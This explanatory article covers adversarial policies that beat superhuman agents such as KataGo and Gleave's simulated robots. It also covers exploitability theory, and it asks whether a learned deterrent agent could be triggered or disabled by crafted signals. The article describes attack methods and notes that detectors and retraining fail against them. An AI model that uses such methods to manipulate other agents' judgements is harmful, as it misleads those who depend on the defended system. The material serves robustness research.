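# Adversarial policies that exploit superhuman game-playing agents, and whether learned deterrents could be exploited the same way

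## Learned agents, their opponents and deterrence

An adversarial policy is an opponent trained to make one particular learned agent blunder. The best-known example comes from the board game Go. KataGo, a free Go program, plays well above the level of human professionals, but Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent that won more than 97% of its games against it (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2023). That opponent plays Go badly. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it, and after more than 2,300 games in a month on a public Go server it ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's level.

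KataGo can lose to a professional who has a head start. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, won a three-game match against it by two games to one, with a head start of two stones, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). KataGo had to make each move within 20 seconds. No professional had beaten KataGo in an official game, even with a head start, until Shin won the second game, according to 천's *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (2026).

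This kind of weakness would matter more in an agent meant to deter others by punishing them for crossing some line. If odd moves can make a superhuman Go program lose from a winning position, perhaps odd signals could make a deterring agent punish the innocent or spare the guilty. Judging that comparison requires some machine learning vocabulary and a few rules of Go.

### Policies, rewards and self-play

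A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose an action based on what it observes. It can assign a single action to each situation, or a probability to each available action. In modern systems the policy is usually a neural network, whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) determine what the agent does.

Reinforcement learning finds those weights by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and the training algorithm shifts the weights so that the agent collects more reward on average over time. The reward can be sparse. A Go program may get nothing until the game ends, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss.

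In a two-player game, the reward a policy earns depends on its opponent. Go is a two-player zero-sum game, so whatever one side gains, the other loses. The usual solution to such a game is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies such that neither player can do better by changing only their own. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose each shape at random a third of the time. No opponent can come out ahead on average against a player who does this. An equilibrium policy in any two-player zero-sum game similarly guarantees a minimum average reward against every opponent, and a policy's exploitability is how far its average reward against its strongest opponent falls below that minimum.

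Self-play trains an agent on games against current or past copies of itself. It needs no human examples, and the opponent improves at the same pace as the agent. It also seems likely to make agents robust. Wang and colleagues note that idealised versions of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, and that self-play tends to find and train away any exploit that is easy to discover. They still assumed that KataGo had weak spots, because Go has around 10^172 possible states and nobody can compute optimal play, but they did not know how hard the weak spots would be to find.

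### How an AlphaZero-style program chooses a move

KataGo follows the design of AlphaZero, a program that Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, built at DeepMind. A single neural network takes in a board position s and gives two outputs:

(p, v) = f(s)

The policy head produces p, a probability for each possible move. The value head produces v, an estimate of how the game will end. Playing Go without search means choosing the move with the highest probability in p.

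Normally, though, the program uses the two heads to guide a tree search. The tree starts as the current position alone and grows by one position at a time. Each round of growth, a playout, walks down from the root through moves the program has already looked at. In KataGo, as Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, describes it, each step of the walk goes to the move c with the highest value of

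V(c) + 1.1 · P(c) · √N / (1 + N(c))

Here V(c) is the average estimated value of the positions examined so far beyond c, P(c) is the policy head's probability for c, N(c) is the number of playouts that have gone through c, and N is the total for c and its alternatives. When a playout reaches a position that isn't in the tree, the program adds the position, runs the network on it and updates the averages. After the last playout, the program favours the move with the most playouts.

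Suppose there are two moves, and the policy head gives A a probability of 0.99 and B 0.01. After 100 playouts, 99 have gone to A, with an average value of 0.6, and one has gone to B, with a value of 0.5. The formula scores A at about 0.71 and B at about 0.56, so the next playout goes to A. If the average values stay the same, B is not tried again until roughly 670 playouts in total. If the policy head had given B a probability of 0.2, B would have scored 1.6 and received the next playout. Search can correct the policy head's initial estimates, but those estimates also guide which moves it explores.

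The amount of search before a move is measured in visits, the number of positions the program examines. Wang and colleagues estimate that the KataGo network they attacked plays like a weak professional without search, ranks among the top 500 players in the world with 8 visits, and becomes superhuman beyond about 128. They estimate that at 512 visits it is more than 600 rating points above the best human. These estimates combine results from matches between different programs, so they rely on the assumption that if A is much stronger than B, and B is much stronger than C, then A is stronger than C by an even larger margin. The adversary is a counterexample, but for these estimates the assumption only has to hold in ordinary play.

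Search also supplies the training signal. The program plays both sides of a game with search switched on, and afterwards the training algorithm adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖w‖²

The first term pulls the value head's estimate v towards the actual result z. In the second, π is the share of the search's visits that went to each move, so the policy head learns to predict those shares. The third keeps the weights w from growing too large. The improved network then plays the next batch of games. AlphaZero started from random play and reached a superhuman level in chess, shogi and Go within 24 hours. KataGo's original main run took 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors and generated about 4.2 million games. Wu added random noise to the search, so that it would try unexpected moves, and varied the rules and the board size, but KataGo still played only against itself.

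### The rules of Go that the attacks use

In Go, Black and White take turns placing stones on the points of a 19×19 grid. The relevant rules come from *The game of Go*, where Tromp and Taylor wrote them to be short and exact enough for a computer.

Stones of one colour that touch along the grid lines form a string, and the empty points next to a string are its liberties. The opponent captures a string by filling its last liberty, then takes it off the board. All the stones in a string are captured together, so a very large string can be a liability.

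Players call a group of stones alive if the opponent cannot capture it against correct defence. A group usually lives by enclosing two separate empty points, known as eyes. The opponent would have to fill both eyes to capture the group, but a stone placed in either one has no liberties while the other stays open. A group is dead if its owner can no longer save it, though its stones may stay on the board for a long time because the opponent has no need to hurry. KataGo's official rules also define a stricter status, "pass-alive", for a group that would survive even if its owner passed on every remaining turn.

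Either player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Under Tromp-Taylor scoring, each side gets a point for every stone it has on the board and for every empty point in a connected empty region that touches only its own stones. Human players normally stop early, agree which stones are dead and remove them before counting. Tromp-Taylor scoring has no such step, which can change the score greatly. For example, if Black has walled off 31 points that are empty except for one dead white stone, Black scores all 31 when the players agree to remove the stone. If both sides pass with the stone still there, the 30 empty points touch both colours and count for nobody, and White gets a point for the stone. KataGo trained under a modified version in which a player can leave such stones uncaptured only if they are inside pass-alive territory, which is provably safe.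 Wang and colleagues used this version for their matches because KataGo had trained under it at least as often as under any other.

Under the last rule, superko, no move except a pass may recreate an earlier arrangement of the whole board. Without some rule like this, two players could capture and recapture a single stone forever.

### What the attacker can do

*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) introduced the threat model that most later work has adopted. Two agents share an environment: the victim, which has finished training, and the adversary, which the attacker controls. The adversary can take only the actions available to an ordinary player, which in Go means placing a stone or passing.

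The victim is frozen, meaning that its policy no longer changes while the adversary trains against it. Gleave and colleagues defend this as realistic: in safety-critical work, developers commonly validate a model and then fix it, so that further training cannot introduce new faults. Freezing also makes the attacker's problem much easier. Call the victim's policy π_v. In state s the victim picks its action a_v at random according to π_v(s), and the next state depends on s, on a_v and on the adversary's own action a. As π_v never changes, the adversary can treat the victim as one more part of the environment, like gravity or the rules of the game:

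next state ~ T(s, a, a_v), with a_v ~ π_v(s)

The remaining task involves a single agent, so ordinary reinforcement learning applies to it. The attacker does not need to know the victim's weaknesses in advance, because rewarding the adversary for winning trains it to exploit them.

Attackers differ in how much of the victim they can see. An attacker with black-box access sees only the victim's actions, though it can play as many games as it likes. Gleave and colleagues used this kind of access. An attacker with gray-box access can also run the victim's network on any input it chooses, but cannot read the weights. Wang and colleagues had gray-box access to KataGo, and they point out that anyone who can run a copy of a program has this access too. An attacker with white-box access can also read the weights.

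A trivial way to beat a strong program is to train a stronger one. To rule this out, Wang and colleagues tracked how much computation their adversary used and looked for a pattern in which the adversary beats the victim but loses to a third player that the victim beats. That pattern indicates a specific weakness in the victim, whereas wins alone might only indicate that the adversary is a better player.

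Earlier attacks on learned agents altered the victim's input directly. The attacker replaces the agent's observation x with a doctored x′, and the agent acts on that. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) first showed this for trained agents in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, using four Atari games and three training algorithms. With white-box access, they calculated whether making each pixel slightly lighter or darker would do more to turn the agent away from its preferred action, then shifted every pixel by the same tiny amount in the more harmful direction. In many cases, a shift of one thousandth of the brightness range, too small to register in an ordinary 8-bit image, cut the agent's score by half or more.

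When Huang and colleagues instead allowed large changes to only a few pixels in Pong, the resulting changes included a fake ball below the real one, and the agent missed the real one. Changes calculated for one agent also harmed others they had trained separately, though less. Xiong, Eappen and colleagues later built a defence for simulated control tasks that detects doctored observations and cleans them up (*Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising*, 2022).

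The Pong attack falsified the agent's observations without moving the ball. An adversarial policy doesn't falsify observations, so every stone in KataGo's input is really on the board. This restriction is closer to what an outsider can do to most deployed systems. Gleave and colleagues observe that a pedestrian can change what a self-driving car's camera records by stepping into the road, but cannot make a building disappear from the image. A trader can place orders that appear in a rival's data feed, but cannot rewrite a third party's orders.

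### Deterrent responses, triggering and disabling

A deterrent response is a punishment that an agent carries out, at some harm to itself, when it judges that another party has crossed a line. For example, a program that guards a company's network might cut off a supplier's connection if it judges that the supplier's machines have attacked. The cut-off hurts both firms, but it is meant to give the supplier a reason not to attack.

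If the program is a learned agent, its policy contains a rule of the form "punish if the line is crossed", but the agent cannot directly observe whether the line was crossed. Something in its network works like a score J(o) for how much its observations, o, resemble a crossing. In the simplest case, the agent punishes when J(o) exceeds a threshold. The policy behaves as though it had such a score, but training may never have produced one as a separate, readable quantity, just as KataGo has no labelled part for "this group is dead".

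Triggering means causing the deterrent response when no line was crossed. In the example, someone sends the guard program harmless but strange traffic, and the program cuts the supplier off. Disabling means preventing the response when a line was crossed. Here, a real attack arrives with, or in the form of, traffic that keeps J(o) below the threshold. Both terms imply that somebody chose the signal for its effect, so if a faulty cable causes the program to cut off an innocent supplier, that is an ordinary error rather than triggering. The party that triggers a response need not be the one that suffers it, since a competitor of the supplier might gain the most.

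An attacker could attempt either one by tampering with the agent's sensors, in the manner of Huang and colleagues, or by taking real actions that the agent misjudges, as an adversarial policy does.

Unlike Go, deterrence is not zero-sum, because punishment leaves both sides worse off. The guarantee that comes with an equilibrium policy in Go therefore does not carry over. Similarly, Gleave and colleagues confined their experiments to zero-sum games because even the optimal policy may be open to exploitation in a partly cooperative activity such as driving. A driver who always brakes to avoid a crash will lose out to one who never does, even without making a mistake. An opponent's success against a deterrent thus does not by itself show that the agent misjudged anything. One has to check whether the opponent crossed a line and how the agent responded.

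## Theory: why an agent that beats experts can lose to a weak opponent

A policy's exploitability depends only on the one opponent that does best against it, and that opponent may be hopeless against everybody else. Let u(π_a, π_v) be the average reward that an adversary with policy π_a earns against a victim with policy π_v, and let u* be what the adversary's side would earn if both sides played perfectly. The victim's exploitability is

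E(π_v) = max over π_a of u(π_a, π_v) − u*

where the maximum runs over every policy that the rules allow. Nobody can compute it for a game the size of Go. But a maximum is at least as large as any single candidate, so any adversary π̂ that somebody manages to train gives a lower bound:

E(π_v) ≥ u(π̂, π_v) − u*

If a win is worth +1 and a loss −1, and the players take each colour equally often, then u* is 0, because any advantage one colour has under perfect play cancels out. An adversary that wins 97% of its games earns 0.97 − 0.03 = 0.94 on average, so its victim's exploitability is at least 0.94, out of a maximum of 1.

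A failed attack does not give an upper bound on how exploitable the victim is. The attacker's win rate can be equally low whether the victim is sound or the attacker stopped training too early.

### The victim as part of the environment

As the previous section showed, a frozen victim's policy becomes part of the transition function, which leaves the adversary with a one-player problem. Gleave and colleagues fold the policy into the adversary's reward function R_a in the same way:

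R′_a(s, a, s′) = R_a(s, a, a_v, s′), with a_v ~ π_v(s)

The result is a Markov decision process, a problem with one decision-maker. The adversary looks for the policy that maximises the sum of γ^t · R′_a over all time steps t, where the discount factor γ makes later rewards count slightly less. Apart from that discount, the solution is the best response in the exploitability formula.

This is much easier than learning to play the game well. The victim's policy is fixed, so the victim can't adapt and undo the adversary's gains. The adversary also doesn't have to be safe against anyone else, so it can leave itself open to replies that this victim never makes. But even if the adversary knows the rules perfectly, it doesn't know the combined transition function, because that function includes the victim's policy. It therefore has to learn by playing.

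### A policy that beats everyone it has met

A small invented game shows how a policy can look unbeatable throughout training and still be highly exploitable. Each entry below is the average reward of the policy on the left against the policy at the top, so +0.8 means winning 90% of games.

| | Novice | Expert | Champion | Oddball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0 | −0.6 | −0.8 | +0.2 |
| Expert | +0.6 | 0 | −0.4 | +0.4 |
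| Champion | +0.8 | +0.4 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Oddball | −0.2 | −0.4 | +0.8 | 0 |

Suppose self-play produces three policies in order, Novice, Expert and Champion, and each beats all of its predecessors. If these were the only policies, Champion's exploitability would be zero and always playing Champion would be the equilibrium. But a fourth policy, Oddball, beats Champion 90% of the time, even though it loses to both Novice and Expert. Champion's true exploitability is therefore 0.8, while Expert's is only 0.4. The last step of training doubled exploitability even though Champion beat every policy it had played.

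In the full game, the equilibrium is to play Expert half the time and Champion and Oddball a quarter each. Against that mixture, Expert, Champion and Oddball each earn 0, and Novice earns −0.45.

More testing against Novice and Expert would not have helped. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) points out that results among a finite set of agents can always be part of a cycle that nobody has fully observed. Without further assumptions about the game, those results don't support strong conclusions about agents outside the set.

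### When self-play reaches an equilibrium

If self-play in this game did discover Oddball, and trained only against its latest policy, it would cycle through the same policies. The best reply to Oddball is Expert, the best reply to Expert is Champion, and the best reply to Champion is Oddball.

Fictitious play, which Brown introduced in 1951, avoids this by having each player choose, in every round, the action that would have done best against the average of the opponent's past actions. Robinson proved in the same year that the two players' averages converge to equilibrium in any finite two-player zero-sum game. The proof covers only the averages, so the actions themselves may keep cycling.

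Convergence can be extremely slow. The usual measure is the duality gap, which is the sum of the two players' exploitabilities. If A is the matrix of payoffs to the first player, and p and q are the two players' average strategies, then

gap = max_i (Aq)_i − min_j (Aᵀp)_j

Karlin conjectured in 1959 that after t rounds the gap is at most of order 1/√t. Yuanhao Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, found a game with ten actions per player where the gap shrinks only like t^(−1/3), even though no ties occur after the first step. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, then proved that no fixed negative power of t bounds the gap in all games. For every whole number k ≥ 2, they construct a game with (k+1)² − 5 actions in which the gap shrinks like t^(−1/k). With k = 4, the game has 20 actions,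 and cutting the gap to a tenth takes about 10,000 times as many rounds. These games are specially built, so they don't tell us the rate for Go, but they rule out any general guarantee that self-play will close the gap quickly.

*Fictitious Self-Play in Extensive-Form Games* (Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver, 2015) extended fictitious play to games with many moves. The exact version converges, but each iteration has to visit every state of the game, which is impossible in Go. The sampled version uses reinforcement learning to approximate the best response to the opponent's average policy, and supervised learning to approximate the average itself. The responses can be imperfect, as long as their shortfall shrinks to zero during training. Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver tested both versions on poker games.

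A program like KataGo doesn't follow this procedure. It keeps its latest network instead of an average over all its past ones, and each update adjusts the current weights only slightly, far short of a full best response. The program can therefore end up exploitable in at least three ways.

Training by small adjustments can stop at a local equilibrium, where neither side can improve by changing its policy slightly, although a very different policy would win easily. Gleave and colleagues expect their attack to work even on victims trained to such an equilibrium, because the adversary starts from random weights, probably far from anything the victim's training explored.

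Another reason is non-transitivity. Balduzzi and colleagues study symmetric zero-sum games between agents such as neural networks, and prove that every such game splits into a transitive part and a cyclic part. In the transitive part, every agent v has a rating f(v), and its result against w is f(v) − f(w), so improving against one opponent means improving against all. In the cyclic part, an agent's wins against some opponents exactly balance its losses to others. Self-play relies on the game being mostly transitive. In two resource-allocation games with strong cycles, the final agent from self-play did worse than the output of each of the three population-based methods they tested.

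Finally, some positions never arise in training. No opponent can exploit an equilibrium policy, even by making terrible moves, so the policy must also play well in the strange positions those moves lead to. Two copies of a strong program don't make such moves. If the program misjudges one of these positions, the mistake doesn't affect its self-play results, and the training algorithm has nothing to correct. A weak player may reach the position by accident, and an adversary can learn to steer towards it.

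### Do real games become more transitive with skill?

Unlike rock-paper-scissors, Go has clear levels of skill, so one might hope that cycles disappear at the highest levels. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes that the games people enjoy are all shaped roughly like a spinning top. Height represents skill, and width represents how much non-transitivity there is among strategies of similar skill. The shape is narrow at the bottom, where strategies lose to nearly everything, wide in the middle, and narrow again at the highest skill levels.

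They prove that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies, which makes the middle very wide. In their construction, each player places stones on their own half of the board in an order that encodes an identity number of about 1,000 bits. Both players then look up the two numbers in a table that lists who should win, and the designated loser throws the game. The table can hold any pattern of wins and losses, including a cycle of this length.

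Czarnecki and colleagues' evidence that the shape narrows at the top comes from experiments with nine real games, not from the theorem. For most of them, they generated about 1,000 search programs per game, with different search depths and random seeds, and played them against each other. They then computed the equilibrium of the table of results, grouped the programs it uses into a cluster, removed them and repeated the process. A large cluster means a lot of non-transitivity at that level of skill. The clusters were largest in the middle and small near the top, but the Go board was only 3×3. *JiangJun* (2023), a paper on Xiangqi (Chinese chess), gives some support from human play of a full-sized game. It found the same bulge at middle ratings in more than 10,000 game records from an online platform.

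Wang and colleagues contrast their KataGo results with this hypothesis because they found a short cycle that includes a superhuman player. KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo.

How much this weakens the hypothesis depends on the version. In the strictest version, strategies fall into layers, and everything in a higher layer beats everything in a lower one. A cycle can't cross layers, so one layer of Go would have to stretch from novices to superhuman programs, which would make the layers useless as a measure of skill. The cluster version still holds, because it only says that each cluster as a whole at least breaks even against the ones below. But the clusters depend heavily on which agents the researchers sample. In the invented game above, Novice, Expert and Champion form three clusters of one policy each. Adding Oddball merges it with Expert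 and Champion into a single top cluster. Czarnecki and colleagues sampled ordinary search programs for Go, none of which had trained to exploit a particular opponent, so they had little chance of finding a policy like Oddball.

At perfect play the narrowing is true by definition, since nobody beats a perfect player on average. The KataGo cycle is mostly evidence against the assumption that a superhuman program is close enough to perfect play to be safe. Czarnecki and colleagues warn that non-transitivity may hurt learning algorithms more than it hurts people, and mention the exploits that human players found in OpenAI Five, a program that plays the video game Dota 2.

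### Nim, where perfect play is known

Anyone can check a network's judgement against the truth in Nim, which nobody can do across all positions in Go. Players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The winner can be found by writing each heap size in binary and counting the 1s in each column. If every count is even, the player to move loses against correct play. Otherwise, that player can win by making every count even. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, the winning move is to remove the whole heap of 9.

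In *Impartial Games* (2022, last revised January 2026), Zhou and Riis trained AlphaZero-style programs on Nim. They chose Nim because the rule for who is winning depends on parity, whether a count is odd or even, which is hard for neural networks to learn. Hiding a small part of a Nim position can remove every clue about who is winning, while a partly covered Go board still gives a fair idea. Nim also stands in for other impartial games, in which both players have the same moves available, because every finite impartial game that the last player to move wins is equivalent to a Nim heap.

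| Heaps | Positions | Search simulations per move | Accuracy of the value head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 50 | 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | 60 | over 60% |
| 7 | 645,120 | 100 | about 50% |

The programs' ratings against their own earlier versions rose in all three games, although with seven heaps the rating levelled off after about 420 of the 500 training rounds. By then, the seven-heap network was judging positions no better than chance, and its first choice of move was barely better than random. The ratings alone would have suggested that the program was steadily improving.

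Zhou and Riis distinguish a champion, which gets the best possible result from the starting position, from an expert, which finds the best move in any position that can arise. A champion can succeed by steering the game into positions it knows. Their five-heap program gave 97.9% probability to the winning first move. But from heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, it gave 97.4% to a losing move, and more than four million search simulations did not correct it. The only winning move received one of the first 64 simulations (1.56%) and about nine of the full total (0.00021%). This is an extreme case of the weakness of policy-guided search described in the previous section. Search did find the winning move in one six-heap position, where that move's share of simulations rose from 0.29% after 1,024 to 99.1% after four million.

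Two control experiments suggest that the network is the cause. When Zhou and Riis replaced the network with lookup tables in five-heap Nim and kept the training procedure the same, move choices became roughly twice as accurate, though the accuracy of position values hardly changed. When they gave each player separate heaps, which removes parity from the strategy, the network learned the best policy within ten rounds of training.

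Zhou and Riis tested one kind of network on Nim, and its design makes the order of the heaps matter when it shouldn't. They left several improved versions of AlphaZero for later work, and they don't claim that AlphaZero-style programs can never master the game. The form of the input matters too. In Riis's follow-up on Queen Mary University of London's *NIM* page, a network that sees only the current position stays near chance, while one that also sees the previous position can learn a local rule for restoring the balance.

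These experiments are relevant to Go because they show that a self-play rating can climb while the network evaluates most positions poorly. However, they did not involve a trained adversary, and parity is probably not the cause of the failures in Go. Chess has isolated cases of the same problem. Zhou and Riis describe a game in which Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program in the style of AlphaZero, missed a forced checkmate in five moves even after examining over a million positions.

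### The cost of finding an exploit

Exploitability is a poor measure of how hard an agent is to beat in practice. Suppose a victim always makes the same move in the same position, in a game without draws. Unless it plays perfectly, some fixed list of moves beats it every time with either colour, so its exploitability is 1, the maximum. This holds for a superhuman program as well as a beginner. They differ in how long the list takes to find, and none of the theory above gives an estimate of that. The convergence theorems concern the defender's training, and the existence of a 2^1000-strategy cycle in Go doesn't show how a learning algorithm could find a useful part of it.

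Only experiments have measured how much training an attack takes. Gleave and colleagues trained their adversaries for less than 3% of the time steps that their victims had trained for. Wang and colleagues used 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's training to train an adversary that beats KataGo when it plays without search, and about 14% to train the one that also beats it with search. These figures are upper limits on the training needed, because a better method of attack might find the same weakness, or a different one, with less.

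## Experiments with simulated robots

The idea of an adversarial policy comes from experiments with simulated robots that take penalty kicks, wrestle, and try to run past each other. Gleave and colleagues trained opponents to beat robots that another team had already built, and in two of the four games these opponents won while lying on the ground. The victims were far weaker at their games than KataGo is at Go, but the experiments include controls that help explain why a victim loses to such an opponent.

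### The games and the victims

Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI built the games and trained the victims for *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017). The games run in MuJoCo, a program that simulates how jointed bodies move and collide. At each time step, a policy receives the positions and velocities of its own joints, the contact forces on its body and the positions of its opponent's joints. It then sets the forces at its own joints. The robots are either humanoids with 17 powered joints or four-legged "ants" with 8.

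Gleave and colleagues used four games:

- In Kick and Defend, a humanoid kicker takes a penalty against a humanoid goalie. The kicker wins if the ball goes between the posts. Otherwise the goalie wins, provided it stays close to the goal.
- In You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to get past a blocker and reach a finish line. The blocker wins if the runner doesn't get there within 500 time steps.
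- In Sumo Humans, two humanoids face each other in a round ring, and a robot wins by staying on its feet after the other has fallen.
- Sumo Ants is the same game with ants.

The victims learned by self-play for 680 to 1,360 million time steps, each against randomly chosen older versions of its opponent. Bansal and colleagues had found that this works better than always playing the latest version. In humanoid sumo, an agent that trained against only the latest opponent won an average of 25% of its games against agents from the other training schemes, compared with 63% for an agent that trained against opponents from the more recent half of training.

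The trained agents looked competent. Kickers feinted left and right before shooting, runners learned to duck under the blocker's arms, and wrestlers knocked each other over with their heads. In a separate test with simulated wind, an agent from the sumo game stayed upright for an average of 372 time steps at the weakest force, compared with 179 for an agent that had only learned to walk.

Bansal and colleagues noticed that after very long training, agents became good against their own opponents but did worse against opponents from another training run. Training three policies together, each against all the others, made the humanoid wrestlers stronger but made little difference to the ants.

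### Training an adversary

Each adversary started from random weights and trained against one frozen victim for 20 million time steps. In You Shall Not Pass that is at least 40,000 games, and it took about eight hours on four processor cores. The only reward came at the end of a game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw.

The training algorithm was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Bansal and colleagues had also used for the victims. PPO plays a batch of games with the current policy, estimates how much better or worse each action turned out than expected, and then changes the policy to increase the average of

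min( r · A, clip(r, 0.8, 1.2) · A )

Here A is the estimated advantage of an action, and r is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The clip function replaces any r below 0.8 with 0.8 and any r above 1.2 with 1.2. PPO makes actions that did well more likely, but the objective stops increasing once an action's probability has risen by 20% in one update. This keeps updates small and training stable.

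Gleave did not expect this procedure to work, because an adversary with random weights loses almost every game and so learns very little from a reward for winning. He told the podcast host Filan (2020) that his co-author Michael Dennis insisted on trying it anyway.

The adversaries had slightly different incentives from the opponents in self-play. Bansal and colleagues gave a blocker its full reward only if it was still standing at the end, and gave a goalie extra reward for touching the ball and for staying upright. The victims had therefore probably practised mostly against opponents that were trying to stand. The adversaries got the same reward for a win whether they stood or lay down.

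Gleave and colleagues also changed a rule in sumo. Under the original rules, the game was a draw if a wrestler fell before its opponent had touched it. Under the new rules the opponent won, which made it possible to win without contact. The victims' training had penalized both wrestlers as much for a draw as for a defeat, so the change doesn't punish the victims for something they had learned to treat as harmless.

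### Uneven results

In You Shall Not Pass, the best adversary won 86% of 1,000 games, while the normal blocker from self-play won 47% against the same runner. The adversary fell down and contorted its limbs without ever standing up or touching the runner, and the runner fell over too. Bansal and colleagues had released only one runner, so this result concerns a single trained network.

Adversarial goalies also spent the game on the ground and did not try to block the ball. They still won more often against the median of three kickers than the best normal goalie did.

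In Sumo Humans, the adversary loses as soon as it falls, so it learned to kneel in the middle of the ring instead of lying down. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against the other two victims, the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games, less than the best normal opponent did. *Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022) later trained a wrestler for this game that kneels on both knees and dodges. The attack performed poorly in Sumo Ants.

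The attack did best in the two games where the adversary wins by default if the victim fails at its task. Gleave told Filan that his team focused on adversarial goalies because they worked better in early trials. He suspected that an adversarial kicker exists but would be harder to train, since it would have to make the goalie malfunction and then score.

Gleave said in the same interview that when the team kept training a normal opponent from self-play against the frozen victim, the opponent did not improve. The two had apparently reached a local equilibrium.

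### Strangeness alone does not explain the losses

Gleave and colleagues tested whether the victims lost because any unfamiliar behaviour, such as an opponent lying on the ground, would confuse them. They ran two untrained opponents, one that moved at random and one that exerted no force. Both won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and in sumo. So the runner could cope with very odd behaviour, as long as nobody had optimised that behaviour against it.

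The same test gives weaker evidence that the adversary caused its wins in Kick and Defend, where the two untrained goalies won as many as 30% to 50% of games. The kickers often missed even when nobody was defending the goal, so some of the adversary's wins would have happened anyway.

### Blindfolding the victim

As the next control, Gleave and colleagues tested a "masked" victim, which had the same weights but received a fixed position typical of the start of a game instead of the opponent's actual position. Masking should remove the adversary's effect if it won through what the victim observed, but not if it won by physically getting in the way.

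These are the blocker's win rates in You Shall Not Pass:

| | Against the normal runner | Against the masked runner |
|---|---|---|
| Normal blocker | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% |

The masked runner, which could not see its opponent, beat the adversary 99% of the time but did much worse against the normal blocker. The trend was similar in the other games, though less clear. These results are the study's best evidence that the adversary works by manipulating the victim's observations. The victim would have won if it had ignored the adversary, so it did not lack the skill to win.

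Whether the runner does better with or without the blindfold depends on which blocker it faces, and which blocker does better depends on whether the runner can see. The runner's safest choice is therefore to mix the two at random, as in rock-paper-scissors. If it wore the blindfold in a random third of its games, it would lose about 57% of all its games against either blocker, compared with 86% against the adversary if it could always see. The 57% figure holds only for these two blockers, since an attacker could train a new one against the mixture.

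Gleave and colleagues were surprised to find such a cycle in these games, because professional footballers and wrestlers reliably beat amateurs. They also point out that more information never makes an ideal Bayesian reasoner worse off on average. But the runner did much worse when it could see its opponent. An attacker could exploit this because the runner's network responded to the opponent's position in ways that helped only against normal blockers.

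### The number of joints the victim can see

Image classifiers seem to be easier to fool when their inputs have more dimensions. Gleave and colleagues expected that attacks on game-playing agents would likewise be easier when the adversary controls more of the numbers in the victim's observation. They compared the two versions of sumo, in which an ant's joint positions take up 15 numbers in its opponent's observation and a humanoid's take up 24. The adversary won far less often with ants, as they had predicted.

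This comparison is weak because the two robots differ in more than their number of joints. An ant has four legs and a low centre of mass, and Gleave told Filan that it stays up under almost any constant force, whereas a humanoid has to balance all the time. The ant is therefore hard to beat by making it fall over. Filan suggested matching an adversarial ant against a humanoid victim, which would vary the number of dimensions while keeping the victim's balance the same. Gleave's team had not tried this because Bansal and colleagues had not trained any agents for such a match.

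### Activity inside the victim's network

Gleave and colleagues also looked at the victim's activations, the numbers that its network computes between input and output. They recorded 128 of these at each time step, x, while the victim played a normal opponent, and fitted a Gaussian mixture model:

p(x) = Σ w_k · N(x; μ_k, Σ_k), summed over k = 1, …, 20

The model describes normal play as 20 overlapping clouds of points, where cloud k has centre μ_k, shape Σ_k and weight w_k. A low p(x) means the network is in a state it rarely enters during normal play. The team then computed the average log-likelihood, log p(x), while the victim played other opponents.

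The adversary produced the least likely activations of any opponent. On a two-dimensional map of the activations, its points formed a separate group and were more spread out than any other opponent's. Other normal opponents produced activations nearly as likely as the original opponent's, except in Sumo Humans.

Unusual activations cannot fully explain the adversary's success, however. The random opponent produced activations only slightly more likely than the adversary's, yet it almost never won in You Shall Not Pass. The adversary must be finding the particular unusual states in which the victim acts badly. In Sumo Humans, a detector based on likelihood would also often flag normal opponents, because those from other training runs produced activations as unlikely as the random opponent's.

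Gleave told Filan that his best guess about the mechanism was that self-play teaches a victim to respond to any cue that helps it win. Suppose the direction a goalie faces predicts which way it will dive, and the kicker learns to step to the other side. A goalie on the ground could twist its limbs to make that cue far stronger than in training, and the kicker would then take too big a step and lose its balance. This would fit the masking result, but nobody on the team had identified such a cue inside a victim's network.

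### Retraining the victim

A natural defence is to train the victim against the adversary. Gleave and colleagues fine-tuned the runner (continued its training) for another 20 million time steps. One version played only the adversary, and another played the adversary in half its games and the normal blocker in the rest.

Both versions learned to beat the adversary, whose win rate fell from 87% in this set of games to around 10%. But the runner that practised only against the adversary no longer played well against the normal blocker. The runner with mixed practice did better, although the normal blocker's win rate against it still rose from 48% to 57%.

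The team then attacked the two retrained runners in the same way as before. The new adversaries won at least as often as the first one had, and they also beat the original runner. Instead of flailing around, they lay flat on the ground so that the runner tripped over them. Gleave (2020), in *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*, takes this as a sign that the retrained runners are meaningfully more robust, because the new adversaries had to interfere physically. Tripping the runner is at least closer to what a competent blocker might do. However, the defence did not measurably reduce exploitability, as the lower bound from the new attack was no lower than the old one.

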